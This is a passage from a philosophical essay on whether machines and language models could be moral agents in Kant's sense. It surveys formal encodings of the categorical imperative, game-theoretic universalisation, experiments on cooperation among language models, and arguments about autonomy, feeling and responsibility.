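We could challenge premise 3 by imagining a robot with one overriding desire, to do whatever morality requires. It uses ordinary means-end reasoning to satisfy this desire and never fails. It seems able to act on moral demands without any other kind of reasoning.

Suppose the engineers delete the desire in an update, leaving the robot's other goals and planning skills intact. The robot can no longer act on moral demands, so by premise 2 they no longer bind it. But by premise 1 they should bind it whatever it wants. If both premises are true, being subject to morality can't depend on a capacity that the robot loses when it loses a desire. The grieving man has the right kind of capacity, because he can still help when his sympathy is gone.

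The objector can answer that an injury might destroy a person's respect for the moral law just as an update might destroy the robot's desire. Kant thinks that no human being can get rid of the predisposition to respect the moral law, but this will not persuade anyone who doubts that we have this predisposition. A better reply is that losing the capacity for respect, unlike losing a desire, would mean losing part of practical reason. This reply works only if respect belongs to reason and isn't just another desire.

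Kant admits that he can't prove this by example. We never know for certain that someone acted from respect alone, because a hidden fear of disgrace might also have moved them. He also says we can't explain how pure reason moves anyone to act. He suspects that his own argument is circular, since our belief that we are free and our belief that morality binds us seem to rest on each other. He responds that we have to see ourselves from two standpoints, as parts of nature and as reasoners who can't regard their own judgments as the effects of outside causes.

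Someone unconvinced by this could accept all three premises and conclude that moral demands bind nobody. Kant recognizes this possibility, and at this stage claims only to have shown what must be true if morality is not an illusion. Others will be more certain that promises bind us than that we have such a capacity, and will reject one of the premises instead. The difficulty applies to people as much as to machines.

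### Humanity and personality

Kant might have been expected to say that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover the moral law. In the *Religion*, he says something close to the opposite. He distinguishes three predispositions in human beings:

- Animality covers the drives to survive, to have children and to live with others. It needs no reason.
- Humanity is a self-love that compares our lot with other people's. It needs reason, but only in the service of other incentives.
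- Personality is the capacity to respect the moral law as a sufficient incentive in itself.

Kant explains in a note why personality is separate from humanity. The most rational being in the world, he says, might think carefully about what it wants and how to get it without ever suspecting that there is a moral law. He adds that if the law were not "given us from within", no amount of clever argument would have led us to it.

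Some commentators consider the note a mistake, even Kant's worst. *Reconsidering RGV, AA 06:26n and the meaning of 'Humanity'* (2013) traces this charge to work by Allen Wood and explains it as follows. Humanity is the capacity to set ends. To set ends, a being must compare their value, which requires standards of value. Kant holds that morality is the foundation of all such standards, so any being that can set ends must already be able to respond to morality.

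The paper replies that this argument uses the wrong definition of "humanity". Kant uses the word for the capacity to set ends in other works, but in the *Religion* it means reasoning that only finds the means to ends supplied by desires. A being with only this kind of reasoning does not choose its ends and has no will in Kant's sense, so Kant can say that it lacks personality without contradicting the rest of his theory. The paper adds that, as far as we can tell, we might be such beings ourselves.

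The reply fits Kant's wording well. It also makes the note relevant to machines, because a system that plans brilliantly towards goals it got from training fits his description of the most rational being. Better planning would not give that system respect for the moral law. Bostrom makes a similar point about intelligence and goals in his orthogonality thesis. If Wood is right, though, a machine that came to evaluate and choose its own ends would already be open to moral reasons, so it matters a great deal whether a machine really chooses its ends.

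### The rational and the reasonable

The American philosopher John Rawls drew a related distinction between the rational and the reasonable in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Rational agents pursue their ends intelligently, and these ends need not be selfish. Reasonable agents are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them if others will. A landlord who triples the rent of a tenant too ill to move may be perfectly rational, but the demand is unreasonable.

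Gauthier tried to derive something like the reasonable from the rational. Rawls thinks this can't succeed and treats the two as separate basic ideas. An agent that was only rational might accept fair terms when it was too weak to get better ones, but would have no interest in fairness itself. Forst, in an essay with the same title as Rawls's book *Political Liberalism*, writes that the book is Kantian mainly because of how it uses the term "reasonable".

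Rawls asks for less than Kant in two ways. He doesn't claim that every rational being must be reasonable, or that the landlord has made a mistake in reasoning. His reasonable agent also keeps fair terms when assured that others will too, whereas Kant says that a rational being can't count on others to follow the moral law but is still fully bound by it. On this point Rawls is closer to Hobbes, but Hobbes's agent wants assurance to avoid becoming prey, while Rawls's agent wants it because it thinks fairness is reciprocal.

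A machine could be reasonable in Rawls's sense without being autonomous in Kant's. If it cared about fair terms for their own sake and kept to them with anyone who did the same, it would differ from a Hobbesian machine, even if its concern for fairness came from training.

### The holy will

Kant says imperatives exist because human beings don't always do what reason requires. A perfectly good will, which he calls a holy will, would not need them. His example is God's will. The moral law holds for a holy will just as it does for us, but such a will cannot fail to follow it, so the word "ought" does not apply to it, and it has no duties or obligations.

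A machine without inclinations would share a holy will's freedom from temptation. The care robot doesn't get bored or want to go home, so if its program always made it keep its promises, it would do so without being tempted to break them. But this is only half of what Kant describes. A holy will acts rightly because it recognises what is good and nothing else can move it. A cash machine isn't tempted to keep your money, but it doesn't recognise that the money is yours. Its reliability also doesn't come from a law of its own, since a programmer could make it cheat just as reliably.

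It is also unclear whether capable machines lack inclinations. Kant defines inclination as a dependence of desire on sensation, so if machines have no sensations, they have no inclinations in that sense. But they can have something that plays the same role. The robot's target of finishing by nine conflicts with its promise to Ruth, much as a wish to go home might tempt a nurse to forget a promise. Wang and colleagues found that language models tended to pick the shorter version of a boring job. A machine with several goals that can conflict with morality is more like a human being than a holy will, and if it had Kantian rationality, it would need imperatives as we do.

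The holy will is also a problem for the view in Haksar's encyclopedia entry that robots can't be moral agents because they have no standpoint from which to struggle against temptation. For Kant, struggle is necessary for duty but not for goodness, because a holy will is perfectly good and never struggles. A machine that recognised the moral law and never felt tempted to break it would therefore be no worse for lacking the struggle. It would still be odd to hold such a machine answerable in the usual way, since there would never be anything to blame it for.

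### Whom the requirement excludes

The requirement doesn't apply to animals. Kant says that everything in nature works according to laws, but only rational beings can act according to their idea of a law. A dog can learn not to steal food, but it presumably can't ask whether it could will its maxim for everyone. Infants can't ask this either. Kantians usually say that infants will normally develop the capacity, which explains why we don't hold them responsible now but do try to teach them.

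Whether agents who keep agreements only for their own benefit meet the requirement depends on whether they could act for other reasons. Kant's shopkeeper may have acted from self-interest all his life, but he is still a moral agent if he is capable of acting from duty. Gauthier's constrained maximizer lacks that capacity if all its reasons come from concern for its own benefit. In that case, the requirement excludes it, even if it always keeps its word.

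Kant distinguishes lacking the capacity for morality from being evil. Let a stand for moral goodness. If the moral law did not motivate us, failing to be good would be a mere absence, worth 0. But it does motivate us, so we can fail to follow it only if an opposing motive wins, and that failure is worth −a. On this view, a nurse who lies to Ruth about her pills to save time has done something evil. If the robot tells the same lie and the moral law does not motivate it, its failure is worth 0, and any evil belongs to the people who built or deployed it.

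How many adults the requirement excludes depends on how strict it is. If moral agents had to act from respect for the moral law alone, there might not be any, because Kant says that human beings usually, and perhaps always, need some other incentive too. He therefore can't require moral agents to exercise the capacity to act from respect alone without excluding nearly everyone he blames.

A second possibility is that moral agents must be able to state their maxims and test them as universal laws. This would exclude many people. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg made reasoning from universal principles the sixth and highest stage of moral development, but later dropped the stage from his scoring manual because he found so few people who had reached it. However, Kohlberg was scoring how people justified their judgments. Someone who asks "What if everybody did that?" is already close to Kant's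 principle, and Kant thinks that ordinary people use it without ever putting it in general terms.

On the most plausible reading of Kant, moral agents need only the capacity to recognise that a demand binds them regardless of what they want, and to act on it. Kant thinks that every human being has this capacity. The hard case is a person with severe psychopathy who understands that other people call an act wrong but has never seen that as a reason not to do it. If such people lack the capacity, a Kantian must say that they have no duties and that we can restrain them but not blame them. If they have it, a Kantian needs evidence other than the fact that they are human, because otherwise someone could credit a machine that behaved the same way with the same capacity.

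## Programming the categorical imperative

A machine could apply Kant's universal-law test without any respect for the moral law, just as a pocket calculator adds correctly without caring about the total. Whether anyone could program the test is therefore a separate question from whether the machine would then be moral. Most work on programming the test refers back to *Prospects for a Kantian machine* (Powers, 2006). Computers handle rules well, and Kant's test seems to produce rules from little more than the form of a maxim. In the essay's 2011 reprint, Powers would settle for a "simulacrum" of ethical deliberation, since many humans may do no better.

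### The obstacles Powers found

Powers considers three views of how the test works:

- **Mere consistency.** The machine turns a maxim into a universal law and deduces whether the law contradicts itself or the facts.
- **Commonsense reasoning.** The machine also uses generalisations that hold only normally, such as that people believe promises.
- **Coherency.** The machine checks whether a new maxim fits the ones it already accepts, much as people revise their beliefs when they learn something new.

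Testing maxims only for consistency may be too weak, since Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, warns that such a test might forbid only obvious contradictions. "Everyone who needs money makes false promises" is not a logical contradiction. It conflicts with the liar's aim only if we add that people stop believing promises when borrowers habitually break them. Programmers can add such facts, but then the verdict depends on which ones they add.

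Commonsense generalisations also have exceptions. In ordinary logic, a new premise never removes an old conclusion. But if we conclude that Ruth will believe the care robot's promise, and then learn that the robot let her down yesterday, we should withdraw the conclusion. Logicians call this non-monotonic reasoning. Computers can do it, though someone still has to write down the generalisations and their exceptions. *Rightful Machines* proposes answer set programming, a method for such reasoning, for machines whose obligations conflict.

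Coherency depends on which maxims the machine starts with. If one of them is "I will deceive anyone I can", a new lie will be consistent with it.

### Means and ends as causes

Powers did not give a worked-out formalisation. Bentzen and Lindner (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, gave one for the humanity formula, which forbids treating anyone merely as a means. Their software needs a model of the situation, which lists the possible actions, what each would cause, which consequences are the agent's goals, and whom each event affects for better or worse. It then applies these definitions:

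- An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals affects them positively and none affects them negatively.
- An action treats someone as a means if it causes something that affects them and that in turn causes one of its goals.

An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also someone it treats as an end. One event causes another here if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first.

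Suppose Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice, intending to keep the money forever. The loan affects Alice and brings about Bob's goal, so he treats her as a means. His goal leaves her worse off, so he does not treat her as an end, and the system forbids the loan.

The definitions also forbid some acts that benefit everyone. In another of Bentzen and Lindner's examples, Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice thrilled. Both women gain, but Alice's happiness isn't one of Bob's goals, so the gift is impermissible. If he adds her happiness to his goals, the gift becomes permissible. Bentzen and Lindner accept that this is demanding, since it means that anyone who takes a taxi must have the driver's earning money as one of their goals.

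This seems too demanding even for Kant. When his shopkeeper charges a child a fair price for the sake of business, the child's benefit isn't among the shopkeeper's goals, so the definitions forbid the sale. Kant says the sale lacks moral worth, but he doesn't think the shopkeeper should have refused to make it. Bentzen and Lindner say they aren't trying to interpret Kant correctly, and they acknowledge that their system doesn't handle one of his own cases well.

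A second, broader definition of a means covers anyone affected by a direct consequence of the action. Suppose a runaway tram will kill five people unless you divert it onto a track where it will kill one. You may divert it under the narrower definition, because the one person's death does not help to save the five, but not under the broader one. The software can apply either definition, but a person has to choose which one.

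### The universal-law test in a theorem prover

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) formalises the universal-law test and runs it in Isabelle, a program that searches for proofs and checks them. Singh adopts Korsgaard's reading, on which a maxim is wrong if it would defeat its own purpose when everyone acted on it. On the alternative reading, a maxim fails only if the act itself would become impossible. That works for promising, which depends on a convention, but not for killing, which remains possible however many people do it. Korsgaard's reading can forbid a mother from killing her crying children so that she can sleep. If all mothers did this, her own mother might have killed her, so she could not count on being alive to sleep.

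Singh represents a maxim as a circumstance C, an act A and a goal G: "In circumstances C, do A for the sake of G." The test then uses the following definitions:

- An agent wills the maxim if, in every possible world where C holds, the agent does A.
- The maxim is effective if G comes about when the agent wills it and does not come about otherwise.
- The maxim is universalised if everyone wills it.
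- If a maxim is not effective once it is universalised, it is prohibited.

Singh adds the last of these as an axiom to an existing logic of obligation, in which an act can be obligatory in one context and not in another. This partly answers Powers's worry about exceptions. Formalising the test also exposed a problem that Singh had not found in the literature. The axiom leads to inconsistency unless it excludes maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast."

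The program can distinguish lies from jokes. A lie achieves its goal only if someone believes it. Singh assumes that if everyone told the same falsehood, nobody would believe it. The universalised lie would then fail, so the program prohibits lying. It permits joking because a joke can amuse people who don't believe it.

Singh wrote eight tests based on what philosophers expect of Kantian ethics, such as that obligations never contradict each other. The program passed all eight. Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation passed two, and the underlying logic without Kant's principle passed none. Singh checked the program against these tests while building it, so passing them is better evidence that it does what Singh intended than that it would judge new cases well.

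### The lying promise, step by step

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, presents the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, or FULL. It includes rules about causes and about willing, and the proofs are on paper. A maxim has the form For(action, purpose). In the main example, Karli considers making her friend Jan a false promise to repay a loan, in order to have money to travel:

For(Karli makes Jan a false promise, Karli has travel money)

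To universalise the maxim, FULL replaces the names with variables:

For every agent a, if a wills that a has travel money, then a makes a false promise to some agent b.

The proof needs three background facts, which a human supplies:

- **Others.** Somebody other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- **Belief.** Promising to repay gets you travel money only if the person you promise believes you.
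- **Trust.** People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

It also needs three rules about rational agents. Such agents do not will both a thing and its opposite, they will whatever follows from what they will, and if they act for a purpose, they take their action to be a cause of it. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose Karli wills the universal law. By Others, somebody else wants travel money, so in the world she wills, that person makes a false promise.
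2. By Trust, nobody in that world believes promises to repay.
3. By Belief, promising to repay doesn't get anyone travel money there. Karli therefore wills that her own false promise to Jan does not get her the money.
4. Suppose she also wills to act on her maxim in that world. Since she acts in order to get the money, she wills that her false promise does get it.
5. She now wills both that the promise works and that it doesn't. A rational agent can't do this, so the maxim is impermissible.

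The conclusion follows, but Trust is far too strong. It implies that a single false promise anywhere would stop everyone from believing promises to repay. But people break such promises every day, and others still lend.

Trust also makes the universal law unnecessary. If Karli acts on her maxim, she makes a false promise. By Trust, nobody then believes promises, and the rest of the proof holds even if no one else lies. To reproduce Kant's argument, we need a weaker fact, such as that people stop believing promises when most borrowers lie. Karli's lie alone would then not stop people believing promises, and the contradiction would depend on everyone else lying too. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional breaches, a point Powers had made in 2006, and plans to add ways to express "few" and "most".

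FULL treats the refusal to help others differently. Its background facts are that everyone wants leisure and that every rational agent needs some help to stay alive. If Karli wills that nobody help anybody, she wills a world in which she is not alive. But she has to be alive to will anything, so this is a contradiction in the will and produces a wide duty. (The care robot is not alive in the first place, so the facts about help would have to be rewritten for it.)

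The formula for the resulting duty oddly keeps the original purpose. Read literally, it requires Karli to help someone *in order to have leisure time*. Olson interprets it simply as a duty to help, which is closer to Kant.

### What humans must still supply

FULL counts a maxim as permissible if no contradiction can be derived from it. So if a programmer forgets to include any fact connecting lies with trust, FULL permits Karli to lie to Jan. A machine given few facts about the world would be very permissive, and it would have a proof for each permission.

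Singh's treatment of the murderer at the door raises a similar concern. The murderer asks whether his intended victim is at home, and the program finds that you may lie to him. Korsgaard argues that the lie is permissible because he is deceiving you about who he is and what he wants. Singh gives the program several assumptions from her argument, but notes that the proof doesn't use them, because they are too weak to produce a prohibition. The program therefore reaches Korsgaard's verdict without using her reasoning.

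People also have to specify what counts as a lie for Singh's program, and who gains and who loses for Bentzen and Lindner's. Olson objects that relying on these gains and losses makes the humanity formula depend on an informal and subjective notion of how actions affect people. For example, the modeller has to decide whether losing a job harms someone who hated it.

Instead of being given facts one by one, the machine could work out what a world governed by the maxim would be like. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, point out that this would take a great deal of computation. Singh and Olson avoid that computation by stating a few facts in advance, but someone has to know which facts will matter.

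Finally, neither system forms its own maxims. Singh imagines a military drone deciding whether to bomb a weapons factory beside a hospital. Before the program could judge the attack, something would have to turn the situation into a maxim and decide whether that maxim should mention the hospital.

### How to describe a maxim

Singh discusses a maxim of lying for easy money that applies only to people named John Doe. The maxim passes because there are so few John Does that strangers would still trust each other if all of them lied. The care robot could narrow its maxim in the same way, for example to breaking promises to patients called Ruth, on Tuesdays, when it is running eleven minutes late. Even if every robot acted on this maxim, patients would hardly notice.

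To dismiss a person's name as morally irrelevant, the machine needs a way to tell which circumstances are relevant, and Singh leaves that to future work. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims and replaces names with variables, which handles the John Doe case. But the same difficulty arises in describing the action. Olson notes that FULL might permit a murder if someone described it as destroying a collection of cells.

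Harmless maxims can also fail Kant's test. Critics worry that it forbids a man to marry another man in order to spend his life with him, since sexual reproduction would stop if all men did this. Singh reports the usual reply, that the maxim's circumstance should be "When I love a man", and that everyone could adopt the maxim in this form. One has to know that people generally marry for love to see that this description is better.

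Suppose I go to the supermarket at seven in the morning to avoid the queues. If everyone did this, the queue at seven would be long, so my maxim would defeat its own purpose. Like a free-rider, I succeed only because other people act differently, but I am not taking advantage of them. I could change the maxim to "I will shop whenever the shop is quiet", and it would probably pass, because shoppers would spread themselves through the day. That result seems right, but I changed the description because I already knew that shopping at seven was innocent.

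People often discover that they are making an exception for themselves when they ask what would happen if everyone did the same, so we probably don't always have to know the answer before we can describe the maxim. If we did, the test would be useless. But Olson acknowledges, citing Herman and O'Neill, that choosing the description probably takes moral judgment. FULL may therefore reduce, but not eliminate, the moral judgment that humans must program in.

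### Hooker and Kim's generalization test

*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) deals with the problem of description by testing the agent's actual reasons. Under its generalization principle, you may act only if you can rationally believe that your reasons are consistent with everyone who has those reasons doing the same thing. Lying because deceiving people is convenient fails this test, since you can't rationally believe that lies would still deceive people if everyone lied whenever it was convenient.

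They imagine a self-driving ambulance that uses its siren for patients who are not emergencies. Its designer has written a separate instruction for each pair of locations and each hour of the day. Each instruction passes the test on its own, because it applies so rarely that other drivers would still make way for sirens. But the designer's real reason for all of them is to transport patients faster. That reason fails the test when stated generally, because drivers would start to ignore ambulances and the siren would no longer save time.

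We can find an agent's real reason by changing a detail of the situation and checking whether the agent would still act the same way. If John Doe would tell the same lie under another name, his name isn't part of his reason. Engineers can run this check more easily on a program than on a person. The check doesn't help when the agent's real reason is peculiar, as with a robot that would break promises only on Tuesdays, but such agents are presumably rare.

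The principle permits some lies. When the police came looking for Anne Frank's family, the people hiding them said they did not know where the family was. Hooker and Kim argue that the helpers' purpose was to avoid giving the family away, which they would have achieved even if everyone in their position had lied and the police had stopped believing them. The result is attractive, but it again depends on how we describe the purpose. If the helpers' purpose was to make the police believe that the family was elsewhere, universal lying would defeat it.

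The principle is harder to apply to neural networks, programs that learn from examples and often produce decisions without reasons. Hooker and Kim suggest a rule like "If this network recommends the siren, use the siren." To test it, designers would need to find out what would happen if every ambulance followed the network. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) develop the approach by deriving from each ethical principle a "test proposition" that an action must satisfy. In the ambulance case, the proposition would be partly a factual claim about how drivers would react, which researchers could investigate.

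### The economists' version

Economists can represent universalising without putting maxims into words. In "Homo Moralis" (2013), Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull describe an agent that plays x against an opponent who plays y and values the result as

U(x, y) = (1 − k)·π(x, y) + k·π(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is the payoff the agent actually gets, and π(x, x) is what it would get if the opponent made the same choice. The number k, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to universalising. If k is 0, only the agent's actual payoff counts.

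The table shows how A values each result in the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier, with the same payoffs.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2/3 | 2k/3 |
| A defects | 1 − 2k/3 | 1/3 |

If B cooperates, A does better to cooperate when 2/3 > 1 − 2k/3, or k > 1/2. If B defects, A does better to cooperate when 2k/3 > 1/3, which is again k > 1/2. So when k exceeds 1/2, A cooperates whatever it expects B to do, whereas Gauthier's constrained maximizer has to recognise other cooperators first.

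Alger and Weibull also explain how such preferences could evolve. If individuals tend to interact with others of their own type, evolution favours a positive k, and the stronger the tendency, the higher the k.

The formula captures universalisation because the agent gives weight to what would happen if both players did the same, even when it knows that they won't. But it doesn't capture duty. Kant's duty not to make lying promises makes no exception for large rewards, whereas at any k below 1, a large enough gain will outweigh the agent's concern for universalisation. Suppose a lone defector gets 3 instead of 1. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 3(1 − k) + k/3, and A prefers to cooperate only if k > 7/8. An agent with k = 0.6 would therefore break its word in this game, though it would keep it in the original one.

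If k is 1, no reward is large enough to sway the agent, but it still chooses whatever would have the highest payoff if both players did it. If the players were two shops and π was profit, both would charge the price that maximised their joint profit, because the formula leaves out the customers. The agent also universalises only because it prefers to, and a different value of k would give it different preferences.

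### Language models that universalise

Language models could supply some of what the formal systems lack, because they can draw on many facts about trust and describe situations in words. Sanwoolu, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, proposes using the categorical imperative both to create maxims for AI systems and to check them. The University of Kansas article *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* reports that Sanwoolu thinks the transformer, the design behind most language models, can fill the role of practical judgment by forming maxims that take account of morally important facts. This argument is philosophical, and experiments have so far tested something simpler.

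In "Cooperate or Collapse" (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource for up to twelve months. In one version they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes, and whatever remains each month doubles, up to that limit. If the lake is full, each copy can take 10 tonnes without reducing next month's stock. Even the best model kept the resource going for the whole year in fewer than 54% of runs. The researchers then told the models that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. With this prompt, the resource lasted about four months longer on average.

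The prompt was based on psychology research by Levine and colleagues, who found in 2020 that people were more likely to condemn using a powerful new fishing hook if many others would like to use it too, even when few actually would. But GovSim's prompt also included the amount the models could safely take. A purely self-interested agent could also use this information, because it loses future catches if the lake collapses. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models restrained themselves because they could not will that everyone overfish.

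Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments and added newer models. They found that large models could sustain the resource with or without the prompt, while smaller models failed without it. This suggests that the prompt mainly helped weaker models with a calculation that stronger ones could do unprompted. To test whether a model universalises for its own sake, researchers would need a case where restraint would not affect the model's future catch.

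Training can build the universalising preference into the model. In "Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences" (2025), Lu, Chen and Hansen first compared existing models with people in standard economic games. GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded too little to incentives, while the reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximizing its payoff. They then trained models on artificial examples of choices to act either like a purely self-interested agent or like Alger and Weibull's agent. Small sets of examples were enough to move the models' behaviour towards the intended type.

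It is less clear what the models learned. A model that picked up the habit of cooperating would often make the choice that fits the formula without considering what would happen if everyone did the same. Researchers could test for this by raising the payoff for lone defection to 3. If they had trained the model with k = 0.6, defecting against a cooperator would now be the correct choice under the formula. A model that had merely learned to cooperate would keep cooperating, but so would one that had learned a strict duty to keep its word.

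## Whether a machine could bind itself by its own principles

If a model is trained to have a strict duty to keep its word, its trainers chose that duty. Many Kantians therefore conclude that no amount of training could make a machine a moral agent in Kant's sense. Others reach the same conclusion because they think that machines have no feelings or that nothing a machine prints commits it to anything.

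### Principles that come from someone else

Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, and Fedotova (2023), in *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent*, argue that machines lack the freedom Kant requires. Their arguments share roughly these steps:

1. A Kantian agent acts on a law that its own reason gives it.
2. A machine acts on principles that its designers give it, directly or through training.
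3. A principle that someone else gives you is not a law of your own reason.
4. So a machine is not a Kantian agent.

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant says that if God were the cause of our actions, a human being would be a puppet, or an automaton like those built by the eighteenth-century French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson. Such an automaton might think, and might believe it was free because the immediate causes of its movements were inside it, but the ultimate cause would be in someone else's hands. Fedotova, who uses this illustration, thinks AI is in the same position because its goals are its makers' goals, and when it does something they didn't expect, they treat this as a fault and correct it.

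Manna and Nath similarly argue that each of a machine's rules is a hypothetical imperative that serves its users' happiness, because designers choose the rules to please those users. They think this would be true even of the categorical imperative if someone encoded it. But this confuses the designers' reasons with the machine's. Parents may teach a child not to lie so that the neighbours will think well of the family, and the child may still grow up refusing to lie whatever the neighbours think. Manna and Nath also say that hypothetical imperatives have an "if-then" form. But "If you have made a promise, keep it" has that form too, and it is categorical in Kant's sense because the condition isn't about what you want.

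Powers answers the third step by comparing a machine's programming with a person's genes and upbringing, which nobody chooses. If a principle from outside could never become a person's own, a nurse who learned honesty from her parents would not be autonomous, and neither would anyone else.

Fedotova is aware of the difficulty. Barbara Herman holds that people need moral training before they can use the categorical imperative, because they must already see that a situation raises a moral question. Fedotova objects that a will formed this way would be under outside influence from the start, and concludes that awareness of the moral law has to come from within. This protects the third step only by assuming that human beings have a source of moral knowledge that their upbringing didn't supply. Kant believed this, but someone who doubts it has no reason to treat people and machines differently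 on this point.

Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker adopt a less demanding view of autonomy in their chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (Kim and Schönecker, 2022). On this reading, our reason gives the moral law its binding force, because we make the law valid for ourselves, but reason doesn't invent the law. It then shouldn't matter who first taught us the law. Benossi and Bernecker still think that robots fail to be autonomous, since robots follow rules blindly and do not act on their own idea of a rule. This is plausible for a machine with fixed instructions, but less obviously true of a language model that can quote its principles, apply them to new cases and point out where they conflict. The model may still be unable to make those principles binding on itself, but the claim that robots follow rules blindly is not enough to show this.

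Fedotova also objects that a human would have to choose a machine's moral principle, and she thinks this makes the choice itself immoral. Her main example is a self-driving car that can't avoid hitting someone. Whoever decides in advance whom it should hit has chosen to sacrifice some people for others, and the car does nothing of moral worth because it only carries out that decision. She thinks designers should instead program machines to obey the law, above all the laws that protect people's rights and freedom.

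The example is not typical, because somebody suffers whatever the designers choose, whereas giving the care robot a rule against lying to patients sacrifices nobody. "Obey the law" is also a principle that humans choose for the machine. Fedotova acknowledges that laws differ between countries, so a designer who followed her advice would sometimes have to decide whether a particular law was good enough to follow.

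### Whether people are free in Kant's sense

In his own chapter of the same collection, Dieter Schönecker argues more briefly from freedom. Morality presupposes that we are independent of natural causes, and the laws of physics determine what computers do, so computers cannot have practical reason. He adds that the randomness in quantum computers would not help, because Kantian freedom is the power to determine oneself by a law, not by chance.

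But Kant thinks natural causes determine human actions too, at least as far as we can observe them. He says in the *Critique of Practical Reason* that if we knew a person's way of thinking and every influence on them, we could calculate their future conduct as surely as an eclipse, and still call them free. He can say this because he locates freedom in what we are in ourselves, which nobody can observe. So we can't show that a computer lacks this freedom by pointing out that it obeys the laws of physics, since a brain obeys them too. We also couldn't show that a computer has this freedom by examining it.

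Kant's evidence for freedom is available to each person only in their own case. He imagines a man whose prince threatens to hang him unless he testifies falsely against an honest man. The threatened man may not be sure he would refuse, but he has to admit that he could. He knows he can because he is aware that he ought to. Kant calls this awareness of the moral law a "fact of reason", and thinks we can't derive it from anything more basic.

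At best, each of us finds this fact in our own case and assumes that other people are like us, which is reasonable because we share a way of life and most of our biology. The assumption is much less reasonable for a language model, because a model trained on human writing would print "I ought to refuse" whether or not it recognised any duty. We therefore have worse evidence of Kantian freedom in machines than in other people, but that is not evidence that no machine could be free.

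### Respect as a feeling

Schönecker puts more weight on an argument about feeling:

1. For beings who can be tempted, the moral law is a command that binds them whatever they want.
2. Such beings recognise that it binds them only through the feeling of respect.
3. Computers have no feelings.
4. So a computer cannot recognise that the moral law binds it, and has no practical reason.

The second step concerns what we know through respect. On Schönecker's reading of Kant, we work out what to do by reasoning, for example by asking whether everyone could adopt our maxim, and respect makes us aware that we *must* do it. A program that runs this test could therefore get all the answers right without understanding that anyone has to act on them.

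To defend the third step, Schönecker uses the philosopher Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. So a complete physical description of a mental state leaves something out. Schönecker then says that we can know everything about what a computer is made of and how it works, and that there is nothing it is like to be one.

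This last claim doesn't follow from Mary's case. If complete physical knowledge can miss an experience, then complete knowledge of a computer might miss one too. Someone who knew everything about the wiring of a person's brain would be in Mary's position, and they would be wrong to conclude that the person feels nothing. The thought experiment therefore gives us a reason to be unsure whether computers could have feelings, which Schönecker himself lists as a problem for his argument.

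Schönecker is more open to the idea that a machine could think. Kant held that an "I think" must be able to accompany all of one's representations, which might seem to exclude anything without a self. Schönecker replies that thinking may only require something that combines contents, and a computer's control unit could do that. Kant also remarked that applying rules takes a power of judgment for which there can be no further rules. Schönecker doesn't conclude from this that computers, which have only rules, lack judgment, because our own quick judgments may follow rules that we aren't conscious of.

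Benossi and Bernecker doubt that lacking emotions disqualifies anyone from being a moral agent. Psychopaths may still be responsible for what they do, and babies are not responsible even though they have plenty of feelings. Fedotova answers that moral feeling is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. Respect is an effect of the moral law on beings like us, so anyone who is autonomous will have it.

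If she is right, feeling can't supply a separate argument against machines, because we would have to know whether a machine was autonomous before we knew whether to expect it to feel respect. Kant's holy will raises a related difficulty, because it is perfectly good without feeling respect. Schönecker replies that a holy being at least has a will, while a computer has none because its states are not about anything. That may be true, but it shifts the argument from feelings to intentionality.

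### A company that feels nothing

Companies provide a test of whether a Kantian agent needs feelings. Kendy Hess argues in "Does the Machine Need a Ghost?" (2018) that they can have Kantian obligations without phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there need be nothing it is like to be a company. According to Hess, a highly organised company can be an agent in its own right. Hess considers three increasingly demanding accounts of Kantian agency and argues that such a company can satisfy all of them:

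- It can act on principles that everyone could adopt, and treat humanity as an end.
- It can give these principles to itself.
- It can act out of respect for the moral law.

Suppose the company that runs Ruth's nursing home adopted a rule against deceiving patients after reviewing its own practices. Under its procedures, the company rejects any proposal that breaks the rule, however profitable, and nobody has to show that lying would lead to lawsuits. This looks like the priority over self-love that Kant makes part of respect, and we can describe it without saying how the company feels.

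Schönecker could reply that a company contains people who feel respect, and that without them its rule would be only text in a file. This is partly right. The clerk who rejects a proposal may not feel respect at that moment, but somebody presumably cared about patients when the company adopted the rule. A care robot has no conscious parts, so the example supports the case for companies better than the case for robots. The example still makes it plausible that an organisation's structure can give moral principles priority over its other aims. But Schönecker claimed that we need a feeling to know that we are bound, and a defender of nonconscious agents still has to say what would provide that knowledge instead.

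### Whether a model owns what it prints

If the care robot runs on a language model and prints "I will be back at eight", has it committed itself to anything? Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that it hasn't. His argument is about moral responsibility in general and doesn't depend on Kant, but it matters here because Kantian agents bind themselves:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
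2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to treat one's actions as one's own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor that capacity.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

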